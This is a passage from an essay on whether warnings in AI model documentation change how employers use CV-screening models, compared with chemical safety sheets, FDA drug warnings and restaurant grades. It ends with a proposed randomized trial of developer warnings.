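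The sheets have still changed some decisions. In a survey that the US General Accounting Office published in the early 1990s, nearly 30% of employers said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a safer one because of information on a sheet. Employers may well have exaggerated, since the survey relied on their own accounts. But purchasing managers plausibly learned more from the sheets than workers did. A manager could compare two products at a desk and buy the safer one, whereas a worker with a hard-to-read sheet had to use whatever chemical was provided.

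If model documentation works the same way, its most important reader is whoever chooses the model at the recruitment firm or buys the software for the employer. A recruiter who sees a score of 5 will probably never open a model card and couldn't change the model anyway.

### What doctors did after drug warnings

The strongest evidence comes from medicine, where insurance and pharmacy records show what doctors prescribed. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies of what happened after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about a medicine. About a third concerned antidepressants.

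Many FDA drug warnings changed prescribing. When the FDA recommended closer monitoring, such as laboratory tests, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug, and monitoring increased only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected prescriptions for others. Repeated warnings tended to have larger but delayed effects, and they reduced new prescriptions more than existing ones. Use fell particularly sharply after warnings about a specific drug, and doctors switched to similar drugs to varying degrees.

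Employers might respond similarly to a warning about a hiring model. Human review of every rejection, like laboratory monitoring, is a task somebody has to keep doing, while switching to another model is a single decision. A developer that publishes an honest warning and recommends human review may therefore prompt little additional review and lose customers to a competitor that has tested nothing. Employers that already use the tool would be the slowest to change.

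Most of these studies compare prescribing before and after a warning, so they can't easily separate the warning's effect from those of news coverage, new research or drug companies' marketing. FDA warnings also have a better chance of changing behavior than AI developers' disclosures do. Doctors have professional duties and may face a malpractice suit if they ignore a warning, and the FDA has far more authority with them than a developer's web page has with employers. If FDA warnings produced only a modest and temporary increase in monitoring, there is little reason to expect more from a warning in a model card.

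### Who reads the warning and who gets hurt

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) argue in *Full Disclosure* that a disclosure rule works only if people use the information in a decision they already make, and have it when they make that decision. Their changed choices must also matter enough to the company that disclosed it to make the company improve its product. A favourite example is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants display at the entrance. A customer who sees a C before sitting down can eat elsewhere, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. Later researchers have questioned whether the grades reduced food poisoning.

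The mechanism doesn't transfer well to hiring. Restaurant customers who read a grade might get sick themselves, but when an employer reads a model's test results, the people who might lose a job opportunity are the applicants, who usually can't choose which software an employer uses. An employer may care about fairness and worry about missing good candidates, but if it loses nothing by discriminating, even perfect disclosure may not change its behaviour. Liability matters here because it makes the employer bear part of the applicant's loss.

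Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) are much more pessimistic about disclosure in general. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they argue that lawmakers keep requiring it because it looks cheap and offends almost nobody, while the people it is supposed to help mostly don't read it, don't understand it or can't use it. Even if each disclosure is reasonable by itself, a person who took all of them seriously would have time for little else. They think neither more documents nor simpler ones would solve this, because the decisions themselves are complicated and most people would rather have advice.

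Much of their evidence concerns ordinary people dealing with mortgages, medical forms and software terms. A recruitment firm makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, employs engineers and can pay a lawyer, so it should make better use of disclosures than a borrower who signs one mortgage in ten years. The argument applies more strongly to a shop owner with thirty employees who buys a screening tool online. For that employer, a default setting that sends every rejection to a person for review would probably do more than a document recommending it.

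The recruitment firm could choose that default, and the developer could also supply one. The developer could publish a tested instruction for scoring CVs without names, and show it to API customers when they set up a hiring product. The firm would then see the advice while writing its own instruction, when it is easiest to follow. No study has tested this on hiring products, but it would avoid two problems that appear in the evidence, because the firm wouldn't have to find a document or work out the remedy itself.

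The evidence for the features of a good warning is uneven. Specificity has the best support, from the prescribing studies, although those compare different drugs and different warnings rather than two versions of the same warning. The evidence for good timing and for including the warning in the deployer's own process comes mainly from Boyd's small experiment and Fung, Graham and Weil's case studies. The case for liability is largely an argument about incentives, supported by interviews in which engineers mention privacy law. A known drawback of liability is that it can make developers less willing to write the warning.

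### An experiment a developer could run

API developers are well placed to replace some of this guesswork with evidence. A developer could identify customers whose products score CVs, send half of them a specific warning with a tested instruction, and check a month later how many in each group had stopped sending names or asking for a single number. If 20% would change their instruction without the warning and 30% with it, the developer would need about 290 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

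Withholding a warning about a known risk from half of the customers would be hard to defend, and in Colorado it could be unlawful if the developer sells the model for use in hiring. It would be fairer to send every customer the same warning and give half of them something extra, such as a prompt on the screen where they edit their instructions. The developer would also need its customers' permission to analyse the text of their requests.

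Such a trial would measure conduct, unlike the studies of downloads and noticing, but it would not establish whether that conduct was lawful. A firm might remove names from applications but leave in graduation years, which suggest an applicant's age. The developer would then record a success while older applicants kept getting rejected, and only the employers' own records of rejections could reveal that.
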